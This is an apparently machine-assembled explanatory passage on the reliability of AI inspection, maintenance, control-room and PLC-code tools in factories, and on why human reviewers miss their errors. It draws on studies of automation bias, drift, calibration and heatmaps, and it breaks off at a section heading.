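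*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes an inspection system with an extremely low threshold for flagging defects. Its developers first computed a threshold that about 1% of good samples would exceed, then used one 7.7 times lower. The system's first stage caught all 20 defects in the test but also flagged 49.3% of the good images, about 113 out of 229. The developers chose the lower threshold using the same test images, so they caution that the perfect catch rate is not an independent estimate.

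A factory can add a second program to filter the inspection tool's flags. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites studies in which this greatly reduced false alarms, but warns that an overly aggressive filter can remove flags for real defects.

Published scores often leave the threshold out. Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested three detectors on images of real production defects. One had an AUROC of 0.974, which is close to perfect. With a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of good parts, it caught 70.7% of the small point defects. (The AUROC also covers other kinds of defect, so the two figures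 describe slightly different sets of images.)

Deng ran the test three times, setting up the detector with a different selection of good images each time. The AUROC varied by about 0.006, but the share of point defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. Two factories using the same software could have very different miss rates if they set it up with different sample parts.

Deng also worked out how many good parts a factory needs before it can promise a low false-alarm rate. Suppose it sets the threshold at the highest score among m good parts. The chance that more than a share α of all good parts would score above that threshold is at most

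(1 − α)^m.

To be 95% confident that an inspection tool's false-alarm rate is at most 1%, a factory needs to test it on 299 good parts without a single false alarm. If it tests only 150 and gets no false alarms, the lowest limit it can claim is 1.98%. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 parts. These figures assume that future parts resemble the sample, so the guarantee no longer holds when the process changes.

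### Maintenance alerts

Predictive-maintenance software also uses thresholds, but it works from a history of sensor readings. For the motor on the bracket, these might be vibration and temperature recorded every minute for a year. The software calculates an anomaly score, which rises as the readings depart from the motor's normal pattern. It alerts the maintenance planner when the score passes a threshold or when the motor's estimated remaining life falls below, say, 30 days.

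An inspection camera usually judges a bracket once, but maintenance software scores the same motor repeatedly. Suppose a plant has 200 motors, seven of which fail in a year, and the software scores each motor once a day with a 2% false-alarm rate. That produces about four false alerts a day, or 1,460 a year. Even if the software predicts all seven failures, only about one alert in 200 is correct. Real false alerts tend to repeat on the same motor, so the planner would have fewer separate cases to investigate, but a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for inspection can still be too high for maintenance alerts to be useful.

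Failures are also scarce in the training data, as the OECD noted, partly because plants replace parts before they break. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses a synthetic dataset about machine tools, in which 66 of the 2,000 test machines (3.3%) fail. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most real datasets contain few machines that ran until they failed. The other machines were still working when their records ended, so their failure times are unknown.

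Estimates of machine life are wrong if they leave out machines that haven't failed yet, as *RULSurv* (2024) warned in a study of ball bearings. Suppose four of ten motors failed, after 6, 8, 10 and 12 months, and the other six were still running after 24 months. The failed motors lasted 9 months on average. Counting the other six at 24 months each raises the average to 18, and the true figure is higher because those six haven't failed yet. A model trained only on the failures would lead the plant to replace its motors far too early.

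Repairs make it harder to tell whether an alert was right. Suppose an alert warns of a worn bearing, the planner has the bearing replaced, and the motor runs well for another year. The repair may have prevented a breakdown, or the old bearing may have been fine. The maintenance log looks the same in both cases. A technician who examines the old bearing may be able to tell, but slight wear doesn't show whether it would have lasted another month or another three years.

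If a plant repairs a machine after an alert and labels its history "no failure", retraining will teach the next model that the vibration before the repair was harmless. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) explains that machines more likely to fail may also get more maintenance, so records of past failures reflect the maintenance policy as well as the machines. The ideal remedy is a randomised trial, in which similar machines get different amounts of maintenance by chance, but few plants would leave a motor running after an alert to see whether it breaks.

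Lower costs don't show that a tool predicts failures well, either. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other national agencies, includes a hypothetical plan for predicting generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan's measures of success include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but software that rarely sent alerts would also cut maintenance costs until a generator broke.

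Vendors and researchers want language models to help decide how to respond to equipment alerts. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 6,690 multiple-choice questions drawn from 118 expert-written rules for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each question gives the sensor conditions that set off an alert, and most ask for the most relevant action. The best model scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the questions, so the models clearly know a good deal about this equipment.

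The models seem to apply their knowledge partly by recognising familiar rules. When the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose it 63% of the time. For example, a model that has learned to link a certain temperature alert with a blocked valve may recommend checking the valve even when the reading is on the other side of the limit. A technician who knows the usual answer might not notice the error, because the advice sounds like the manual.

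Language models can also get a plant's records wrong. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examined failures on a maintenance benchmark and found miscounted events and invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings. Many of these errors came from asking a language model to count or look things up, which an ordinary database query does reliably.

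### Alarms and advice in the control room

When an alarm sounds, a control-room operator has to work out the likely cause, weigh the possible responses and act before the plant reaches a protective shutdown (*OperAItor*, 2026). AI tools can add their own alarms, recommend a response, or do both.

A nuisance alarm is one that needs no action. If software watches 500 signals in a plant and each gives just one false alarm a week, the operators get about 71 false alarms a day, or one every 20 minutes. A real fault is then harder to pick out, particularly since one stuck valve can disturb several pressures and temperatures and set off a cluster of alarms. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes. They advise plants to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, which is the calculation that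 gave 32% for the brackets.

Recommendations can fail in more ways than alarms can. *OperAItor* names three possible errors by language models: diagnosing the wrong fault, proposing an unsuitable action, and proposing an action that the equipment can carry out but that is undesirable in the current state of the process. The last is probably the hardest to spot. For example, opening a cooling valve may be the standard response to a hot reactor but a bad idea when the vessel downstream is nearly full.

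Software can check some of this advice before an operator sees it. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests recommendations against a plant's written rules and models. The test depends on the quality of those rules, so an incomplete procedure can produce a misleading result. It also cannot show how operators would respond to the advice. Learning that requires experiments with people in control rooms.

### Controller code from language models

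Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control much factory equipment. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a program and sets its outputs many times a second, in a cycle called a scan. Language models can now write these programs from a plain-language description, but the programs can fail in ways that depend on timing.

A generated control program can issue every command in the right order and still fail. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, describe one that tells a gripper to close on a part, waits a fixed time and then starts a lift. If the gripper closes a little slowly, though still within its specification, the lift rises without the part. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip before starting the lift.

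The researchers built a simulated plant to catch such errors and ran 100 tasks in it, each under several operating conditions. GPT-5.5 wrote each program in one attempt, without feedback. It succeeded in 84.0% of easy cases, where the program controls a single function, and 24.5% of hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment.

The study counted safety violations separately because a program can finish its job and still break a safety rule, for example by making a prohibited movement. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a rule in 65% of the cases that ran when the task involved positioning equipment, and in 32% when it involved handling parts.

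Kim and colleagues also tried four workflows that add checking steps, but none brought a consistent improvement. In one failure, the program would not release a part until the receiving device confirmed that it had the part, but the device could not confirm this until the part was released. The program passed the checks because they contained the same misunderstanding. Hamdi and colleagues found the same pattern in finite element code, where the tests a model wrote sometimes repeated the mistake in its code.

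A brief error can also disappear before anyone checks for it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan. Across eight language models and several ways of using them, 84.0% of the programs compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly. The researchers then tried looser checks on 157 faulty programs from five of the models. Comparing only the final outputs missed 98 of them, and comparing every fifth scan missed 34.

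In one of their examples, a program from the 2024 model GPT-4o had to move each of four stored values one place along when a new value arrived. If the row held 1111 and a 0 arrived, the result should have been 0111. The program copied the 0 into the first place, then copied the first place into the second, and so on, which gave 0000. Two scans later a reset cleared the row, and the outputs matched again. On a real production line, two wrong scans might have no effect or might open a clamp.

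### Drift

Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the process or its data move away from what the model learned from. Suppose a lamp over the weld camera grows dim, so that cracks stand out less and every bracket's score falls slightly. This has the same effect as raising the threshold. If the scores fall far enough, the factory moves from the middle row of the threshold table to the bottom row. Flags drop from 291 to 133, which looks like better welding to a manager who watches the reject rate, but missed defects rise from 7 to 17.

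A new steel supplier can have the opposite effect. If the new plates are shinier, a model trained only on the old finish may give good brackets high scores and flag many of them. People notice this sooner because the extra flags make work for them. Tool wear is more gradual. A blunting cutter leaves a slightly larger burr each day, so each day's parts look much like those of the day before. If the factory keeps retraining the model on recent parts without checking them, the model may come to treat the burrs as normal.

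Most of the published measurements concern lighting. MVTec AD 2 is a public benchmark with pictures from eight inspection scenarios, each under at least four lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one detector's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% when the test mixed the lighting. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss with a method designed to cope with such changes. The method's F1 score was 57.4% on the standard private test and 54.4% with mixed lighting. An F1 score is high only if a detector finds most of the defective area and marks little else. The two papers use different measures, so the drops are not strictly comparable. Newer methods seem to tolerate lighting changes better, but they still outline defects rather poorly on this benchmark.

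The effect also depends on which lighting change occurs. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) split one detector's results by lighting condition. Overexposure slightly improved its AUROC, while another lighting change lowered it by 6.7 points. A second version's AUROC fell by only 2.5 points under that same change, but its score for locating defects fell by 9.3 points under a different one. These comparisons rank good and bad images taken in the same light, so they don't measure the harm done when all the scores shift but the threshold stays the same.

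A factory can look for drift by charting how many parts the tool flags. In the bracket example, it should flag about 29 in every 1,000, and the count will nearly always fall between 13 and 45 if nothing has changed. The dim lamp would lower the count to about 13, which is easy to overlook because it is at the edge of that range. Over 10,000 brackets, the expected range is roughly 240 to 340, so a count of 133 would stand out. The chart needs a lot of parts to reveal a moderate change, and it cannot show whether flags fell because the camera got worse or because the welding improved.

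To check whether the inspection tool has become less accurate, the factory can regularly run a kit of known good and known defective brackets past the camera. If the tool used to catch 93 of the kit's 100 defective brackets and now catches 83, the camera or the model is at fault. Inspecting a random sample of passed parts is less effective because it can easily include no defective parts. When 1 passed part in 1,387 is defective, a sample of 100 has only a 7% chance of containing at least one defective part.

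People's corrections are another source of evidence. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose a timeline that marks each time an inspector overrules the software, so that clusters of corrections stand out. This should work well for false alarms but not for misses, which inspectors rarely see.

A maintenance planner has no set of motors known to be near failure for testing an AI tool's predictions. For predictive maintenance, CISA and its partners suggest logging all the system's inputs and outputs and using statistical checks to find unusual predictions. They also advise plants to decide in advance how poor the outputs must become before they return to a system without AI.

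### The risks that nine agencies listed

The same guidance, published on 3 December 2025, lists ten risks of using AI in operational technology. Three of the nine agencies that wrote it are American, and the others are from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary. It is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the risks apply equally to a bracket factory.

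| Risk | What the agencies warn about |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers can manipulate data, models or software to cause wrong outputs or bypass safety measures |
| Data quality | Good, consistent sensor data are hard to collect, and a model is only as good as its data |
| Model drift | Accuracy can fall when new data differ from the training data |
| Lack of explainability | Staff may struggle to find out why a model erred, which slows repairs and audits |
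| Operator load and needless downtime | False alarms distract operators and can stop production |
| Regulatory compliance | Rules may require a record of decisions that is hard to produce for AI |
| Dependency | Operators may miss what the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand |
| Interoperability | AI may not fit existing equipment, protocols and data formats |
| Complexity | The added parts make faults harder to trace |
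| Reliability | AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can give operators invented information |

When discussing reliability, the agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They say predictive models are typically used near the equipment and language models in business systems.

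A study published eight months later gives some contrary evidence. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), who works for the chemical company SABIC, put language models in charge of responding to disturbances in a simulated chemical plant. Claude Sonnet 5, set to reason at length, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 test runs, while basic automatic control failed in 15.

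The model could only adjust set values within limits, turn on protections that engineers had already built, run approved procedures, shut the plant down in an orderly way or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly. Separate software checked each proposal against operating limits and simulated the larger changes before applying them.

Much of this success may be due to that arrangement. A fixed table of rules using the same interface also kept the plant within its limits, even though it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, while the language model identified it in all 15. A conventional controller designed by experts also succeeded in all 39 runs.

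In one failure, Claude Sonnet 5, on a setting with less reasoning, diagnosed a sticking valve when the real cause was a change in feed composition. All of its actions passed the checks because they were permissible for a sticking valve, and the simulation behind the checks had no data on the feed change. The level in one vessel rose until a conventional interlock shut the plant down. Alhazmi's results justify further testing of language models that propose actions within fixed limits, but they don't justify handing over the interlock, which stopped the plant when the model was wrong.

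## Why do people miss the tools' errors?

Unlike Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, the bracket has no interlock to guard against an AI tool's errors. If an assistant applies the wrong load or a camera misses a crack, a person usually has to catch the mistake, and people often miss it.

One common reason is automation bias, which means relying on a tool's output, or on the absence of a warning, without giving enough weight to other evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, where someone does the wrong thing because the tool recommended it, such as replacing a sound bearing after a false alert. It can also lead to an error of omission, where someone fails to act because the tool gave no warning, such as a packer shipping a cracked bracket that the inspection camera didn't flag.

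People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. If most of the day's flags were false, an inspector may release a flagged bracket that is cracked, which is as dangerous as releasing one the camera missed.

### Four ways to overlook the same mistake

In the earlier example, the script spread the motor's 500 newtons evenly along the plate and reported 90 megapascals instead of 180. Simulation software can usually draw the load as arrows on the part, and here all the arrows should be at the motor hole. The engineer might accept the 90 without opening the picture. She might open it, as she always does, and close it without noticing where the arrows are. She might notice that they are in the wrong place but assume there is a good reason for it. Or she might study the picture carefully but not know where the arrows belong.

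A company rule requiring engineers to open the picture would help only if she had been skipping it. To find out which of these failures is common, researchers need a record of what people looked at and what they took in.

### What operators checked before accepting a wrong diagnosis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran itself, but occasionally a fault occurred, such as a valve sticking open. An alarm then went off, and the student had to work out which of nine faults it was and order the right repair. Two small side tasks, including writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute, competed for the student's attention.

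A software aid offered a diagnosis for each fault. It was not a machine-learning system, and the researchers decided when it would be wrong. To verify a diagnosis, a student had to click on hidden readings, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. The log therefore showed which readings each student had opened.

The first experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without the aid, the second got a diagnosis from it, and the third also got a list of actions. The fourth group's aid did all this and carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. All the students had passed a test on the system, and the researchers had told those with the aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the 19th incorrectly.

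Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to identify.

Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 11 had opened them all. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

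In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after each student responded to a final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report the readings. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason.

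Eleven people are too few to give reliable proportions. But poor memory alone probably doesn't explain the failed answers, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. Few students seem to have deliberately trusted the aid over contrary evidence. Lack of knowledge is also an unlikely cause, since the students had trained for this task and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. Most of the errors came from incomplete checks or from complete checks made without much attention. An engineer's signature confirming that she opened the results is therefore weak evidence that she would have noticed a mistake in them.

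Students also checked less when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they completed about 98% of the necessary steps when verifying a diagnosis took two readings, but 91% when they also had to change a setting and watch what happened. The group whose aid carried out the repairs was the most likely to skip those changes. That group also ordered repairs after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnoses. For an engineer, running the solver again with smaller elements similarly takes more effort than glancing at a stress plot.

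It is less clear whether people follow a wrong recommendation more readily than a wrong diagnosis. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots used one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One told them where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots given wrong information did worse than they did with no aid, especially when the aid also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues found no such pattern. The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of students who got only a diagnosis, 50% of those who also got a list of actions and 36% of those whose aid did the repairs. With 14 students per group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

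The error rate also varies a lot between experiments. In two earlier studies with a similar life-support task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. These figures may not apply to a factory's staff, particularly because all the participants had used the aid for hours rather than months. The experiments also measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so they give no direct estimate of how often a packer would overlook a crack that a camera had missed.

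### Where control-room operators look

A more recent experiment used AI advice and recorded where people looked. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 graduate students of chemical engineering ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone had alarms and on-screen procedures for responding to them. About half also had a box of AI suggestions, which could identify a developing fault before the alarm sounded, list the steps to take and give an exact value for a controller. Participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, including one in which the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed.

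Eye-tracking maps from 17 participants showed that, during a critical alarm, those with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. The AI group also reacted and recovered faster, and its control actions were closer to what the operating manual prescribed. They reported less workload but scored lower on situational awareness, an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. (The paper's abstract reports an increase in awareness, but its results section reports a decrease.) The final consequences for the plant were about equally serious in both groups.

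The researchers did not plant any AI errors, so the study doesn't show that anyone missed one. They treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, and in one measure they counted any departure from the suggestions as human error. A participant who rightly overruled the AI would have scored worse on that measure. The results do show that participants gave less attention to the procedures. This saves time when the advice is good, but the procedures are among the things people would need to spot bad advice.

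Abbas and colleagues also compared six participants from the AI group individually. Those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while the least experienced participant ignored the procedures and followed the AI. If that pattern holds more widely, the people who check least are also the least able to recognise a mistake. But one of the more experienced participants, who relied on the procedures, took longer, had more alarms and failed to recover the plant. That participant later gave the AI a higher trust score than someone who had followed it, perhaps because its advice would have helped.

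When a second problem set off a flood of alarms, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. Participants deviated further from the suggested values, opened more procedures and took longer to act. Operators need time to follow and verify even good advice, and they have the least time when something goes wrong at the plant.

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that more automation on production lines reduced operators' workload but made them slower and less accurate in unusual situations. Poorly designed outputs led some operators to trust the system too much and others to be too cautious.

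### Designers' confidence in the AI and in themselves

A bad design suggestion can be harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis because a design problem rarely has one right answer. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) studied teams whose members worked in different places, and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. Help from a deep-learning AI improved the early results of low-performing teams but made high-performing teams do worse before and after the change.

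Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes the task as designing truss bridges, which are frames of connected bars. It reports that mental overload and misplaced confidence gave the strong teams an "illusion of success". There may also be a simpler explanation. If the AI's designs are worth 70 points, a team that would score 50 alone gains by copying them, while a team that would score 85 loses. The strong team needs to recognise which suggestions are worse than its own ideas, a skill the weak team can do well without.

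In a later experiment, reported in *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams designed drones and planned their operations while the problem changed, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. The AI-assisted teams outperformed the human-only teams and explored a wider range of options. The paper attributes the gains to AI with an appropriate interface, so the harm to strong teams in the bridge study may have come from the particular tool or task used there. Both experiments predate today's language-model assistants.

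Confidence may help explain why a designer accepts a poor suggestion. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied how both kinds of confidence change and how they affect the use of AI advice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes an experiment on the same question, in which participants chose successive changes to a truss to make it stronger for its weight. The quality of the AI's suggestions changed without notice, and participants' confidence in the AI changed after poor suggestions but not after good ones.

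*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work by Chong and colleagues as evidence that people's self-confidence may influence their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does. Carnegie Mellon University reports that people often blamed themselves when the AI performed badly. This affected their confidence in their own judgement and could start a vicious circle in which they kept relying on poor advice.

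A warning that makes an engineer trust her assistant less may therefore have little effect if she trusts herself even less. Newcomers to simulation are particularly at risk. Closer attention would not have been enough for the researcher in Chiang and He's graphene project without some knowledge of what the gas should do.

### Whether better tools hide their errors

People may find a tool's errors harder to catch as the tool becomes more reliable, partly because it becomes more sensible to ignore weak evidence of an error. For example, seven of the 9,709 brackets that the inspection tool passed were defective. Suppose a packer sometimes notices a faint line on a bracket, and such lines appear on 60% of defective brackets and 5% of good ones. She would see them on about 4 defective brackets and 485 good ones, so less than 1% of the brackets with lines would be defective. If the tool had missed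 50 defects instead of seven, about 6% of them would be. As the tool improves, she is right more often to let a bracket with a line go, so she becomes more likely to let a defective one go too.

Habit can also make people miss errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each correct diagnosis raises people's trust in the aid, so they check it less, and checking less has no bad consequences because the aid is nearly always right. A failure sharply lowers trust. In their second experiment, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one early failure.

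The remaining errors may also be inherently harder to spot. If developers improve a camera system until it finds every wide crack, the cracks it still misses will be narrow ones, which people also struggle to see.

The second experiment partly tested the claim. Before the final wrong diagnosis, half the students had seen the aid give five correct diagnoses in a row, and the other half had seen 20. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and five of 44 after the long one, so there was no sign that a longer run of success made them more careless. But with so few errors, the true difference could still be about ten percentage points in either direction. The experiment also varied how long the aid had been right, not how often it was wrong, and the longest session took only two hours.

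Having seen the aid fail made a clearer difference. Half the students in each group were given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen a failure. The students who had seen an early failure also kept checking more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%), even after their trust had partly recovered.

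People usually use a more reliable tool for longer before they see it fail. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a new user has an 8% chance of getting through 50 outputs without an error. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 95%. Most users of the more reliable tool will therefore see their first error after a long run of correct outputs.

A more reliable tool can be safer even when people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the inspection tool improves from an average of seven misses to 3.5. If reviewers used to catch 90% of the misses, more defects would escape only if that rate fell below 80%. If the tool improved to 0.5 misses, fewer defects would escape than before even if reviewers caught none of them.

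The evidence partly supports the idea that rare errors are harder to catch, but it doesn't show that improving a tool makes the person and the tool perform worse together. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective human oversight of AI.

### What imperfect review is worth

The inspection example shows how much the quality of review matters. If people catch 90% of the tool's seven misses, 0.7 defective brackets escape on average. If they catch 30%, 4.9 escape. To look for these defects, they have to examine all 9,709 brackets that the tool passed, which takes about 13.5 hours at five seconds each. That is about two hours per defect found if they catch 90%, and more than six if they catch 30%.

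According to Gaube and colleagues, human oversight can also introduce errors. If an inspector wrongly rejected 1% of the good brackets that the tool had passed, the factory would lose 97 of them. The table below assumes that the inspector who handles the flagged brackets wrongly releases 4 of the 93 defective ones.

| Arrangement | Brackets a person examines | Defective brackets that escape |
|---|---|---|
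| Tool alone; the factory scraps every flagged part | 0 | 7.0 |
| Tool, with a person checking the flags | 291 | 11.0 |
| The same, plus a review that catches 30% of misses | 10,000 | 8.9 |
| The same, plus a review that catches 90% of misses | 10,000 | 4.7 |
| Person alone, catching 80% of defects | 10,000 | 20.0 |
| Person alone, catching 95% of defects | 10,000 | 5.0 |

Scrapping every flagged part lets fewer defects through than having a person check the flags, but it also wastes 198 good brackets.

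The table also shows that a tool can reduce the number of escaped defects even when people review its output poorly. If reviewers catch only 30% of the defects the tool misses, 8.9 defective brackets escape, less than half as many as with an unaided inspector who catches 80% of all defects. An unaided inspector would have to catch more than 91% to do better.

But the inspector may perform differently when she uses the tool. Someone who finds 95% of defects without it might find only 30% of the defects it misses, because those are harder to see or because she expects to find nothing. If so, buying the tool would raise the number of escaped defects from 5 to 8.9. Her supervisor might not notice, since she still examines every bracket. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

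A factory can test whether the tool helps by running the same batch, containing known defects, through the tool alone, inspectors alone, and inspectors using the tool. It should count the defects that escape, the good parts rejected, and the hours worked. The batch needs many defects that the tool misses, because a fair estimate of the catch rate might take 100 of them and ordinary production supplies only seven per 10,000 parts. It also needs enough good parts to keep defects rare, or the inspectors will be more alert than on a normal day.

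The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison. The aid diagnosed 18 of 19 faults correctly, or 95%, and students without it diagnosed about 91% correctly. Students with the aid got nearly all of the first 18 right, and 57% of them rejected its wrong diagnosis of the last one. Assuming that those who rejected it found the correct diagnosis, aided students were right about 98% of the time overall, better than the aid or unaided students, even though 43% missed the aid's error.

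If their behaviour stayed the same, the students would do better without the aid only if it were right less than about 79% of the time. These percentages give every mistake equal weight, but some mistakes may be more serious than others. Over the 19 faults, students made an average of about 1.7 mistakes without the aid and about 0.4 with it, so the aid was worth using unless a mistake made with it was about four times as serious as one made without it.

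## Do explanations and published limits help users judge a tool?

Software companies often try to help users catch errors by telling them more about the tool. Some of this information comes with a single output, such as a confidence score next to a flagged bracket or a coloured patch over a photo of its weld. Other information describes the whole tool, such as its training data and the jobs it is unsuitable for. CISA and its partners use "explainability" for information about why a system gave a particular output and "transparency" for information about how the whole system works.

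An explanation may make an inspector agree with the software more often, whether the software is right or wrong. That can raise her accuracy if the software is more accurate than she is, but it won't help her find its mistakes.

### What a confidence score means

Suppose the inspection software shows "90%" beside a bracket as the chance that it is defective. The score is calibrated if about 90% of all the brackets with that score really are defective, and the same holds for every other score:

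P(defective | score = s) = s.

A factory can test this by grouping past brackets by score and counting the defective ones in each group. Testing extreme scores requires large groups. If a 99% score is accurate, the factory should expect about one error in 100 brackets. But if the software shows 99% and is right only 97% of the time, a sample of 100 still has a 19% chance of containing one error or none.

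A score can be calibrated without being useful. In a factory where 1% of brackets are defective, software that gives every bracket a 1% chance of being defective is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the inspector decide which brackets to check. A score can also lose its calibration even if the software doesn't change. In the earlier inspection example, better welding cut the share of correct flags from 32% to about 4%. A score of 32% on every flag would have been accurate before the improvement and about seven times too high afterwards.

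Users can mistake some scores for probabilities. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested inspection software at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The software compared a photograph of each circuit board with photographs of faultless boards and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a higher likelihood of a defect. Without that instruction, a worker might reasonably have read 85 as an 85% chance that the board was fine. In fact, 26 of the 29 boards that scored below 90 were defective. That share depends on how common defects are. In the test, 14% of the boards had defects. If only 1% had them, about 35% of the boards below 90 would be defective.

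The same paper reports an experiment with chest X-rays, where the score was even harder to interpret. A neural network estimated the probability that an X-ray showed a lung lesion, an area of abnormal tissue. To match the factory's scale, the researchers reversed the probabilities and rescaled them so that their chosen cut-off fell at 90. Suppose the cut-off was a 40% chance of a lesion. Probabilities from 0% to 40% would then correspond to scores from 100 down to 90, and higher probabilities to scores from 90 down to 0. A drop in the score from 95 to 90 would mean the estimated chance had risen by 20 percentage points, while a drop from 90 to 85 would mean a rise of about 3.

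When an AI assistant writes that it is 95% sure of a stress value, it generates that number as part of its text, and an engineer shouldn't assume that anyone has compared such numbers with actual results. However, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a study in which people with and without a background in AI trusted numerical explanations more than was warranted.

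### How software makes a heatmap

A heatmap colours an image to show which areas mattered most to a model's output. One simple method, called occlusion, covers a small part of the image with a grey square, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. If covering the left end of a weld sharply lowers the defect score, the software colours that end red.

The Siemens experiment used an anomaly heatmap. The software compares each point on a board with the same point on faultless boards, and colours large differences yellow, orange or red and small ones blue. The X-ray experiment used Grad-CAM, which uses data from inside the neural network. The network divides an image into a coarse grid and records how strongly various patterns appear in each cell. Grad-CAM calculates how much the output would change if each pattern were slightly stronger. It uses these amounts as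 weights to add up the pattern strengths in each cell, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

An anomaly heatmap shows where a board differs from good ones, even if the difference is a harmless speck of dust. Grad-CAM shows roughly which parts of an image supported a network's answer. Neither explains why an area is highlighted, so an inspector who sees a red patch on a bracket's weld has to look at the weld to find out whether the patch comes from a crack, a scratch or a reflection.

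Blue areas on a heatmap are easy to misread. They show where the model found nothing unusual, so a crack it cannot detect will normally be blue. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, expect that a heatmap will usually highlight nothing when the software misses a fault. If so, heatmaps help least with misses, which are already the hardest errors to find.

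A heatmap can also misrepresent the model. Müller and colleagues point out that different methods can produce very different heatmaps for the same model. Senoner and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with two other methods on the eight X-rays their software had flagged. The average correlation with the Grad-CAM maps was 0.92 for one method and 0.63 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers considered the maps similar, though 0.63 leaves room for visible differences. Maps that agree can still be wrong. Three of the eight flags were false alarms, so any area the maps marked on those X-rays contained no lesion.

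*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises research on industrial inspection for presenting heatmaps that seem to highlight the right area without checking whether the highlighted pixels drive the model's prediction. One way to check is to blank out those pixels and see whether the score changes more than when the same number of other pixels are blanked out.

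### The Siemens factory experiment

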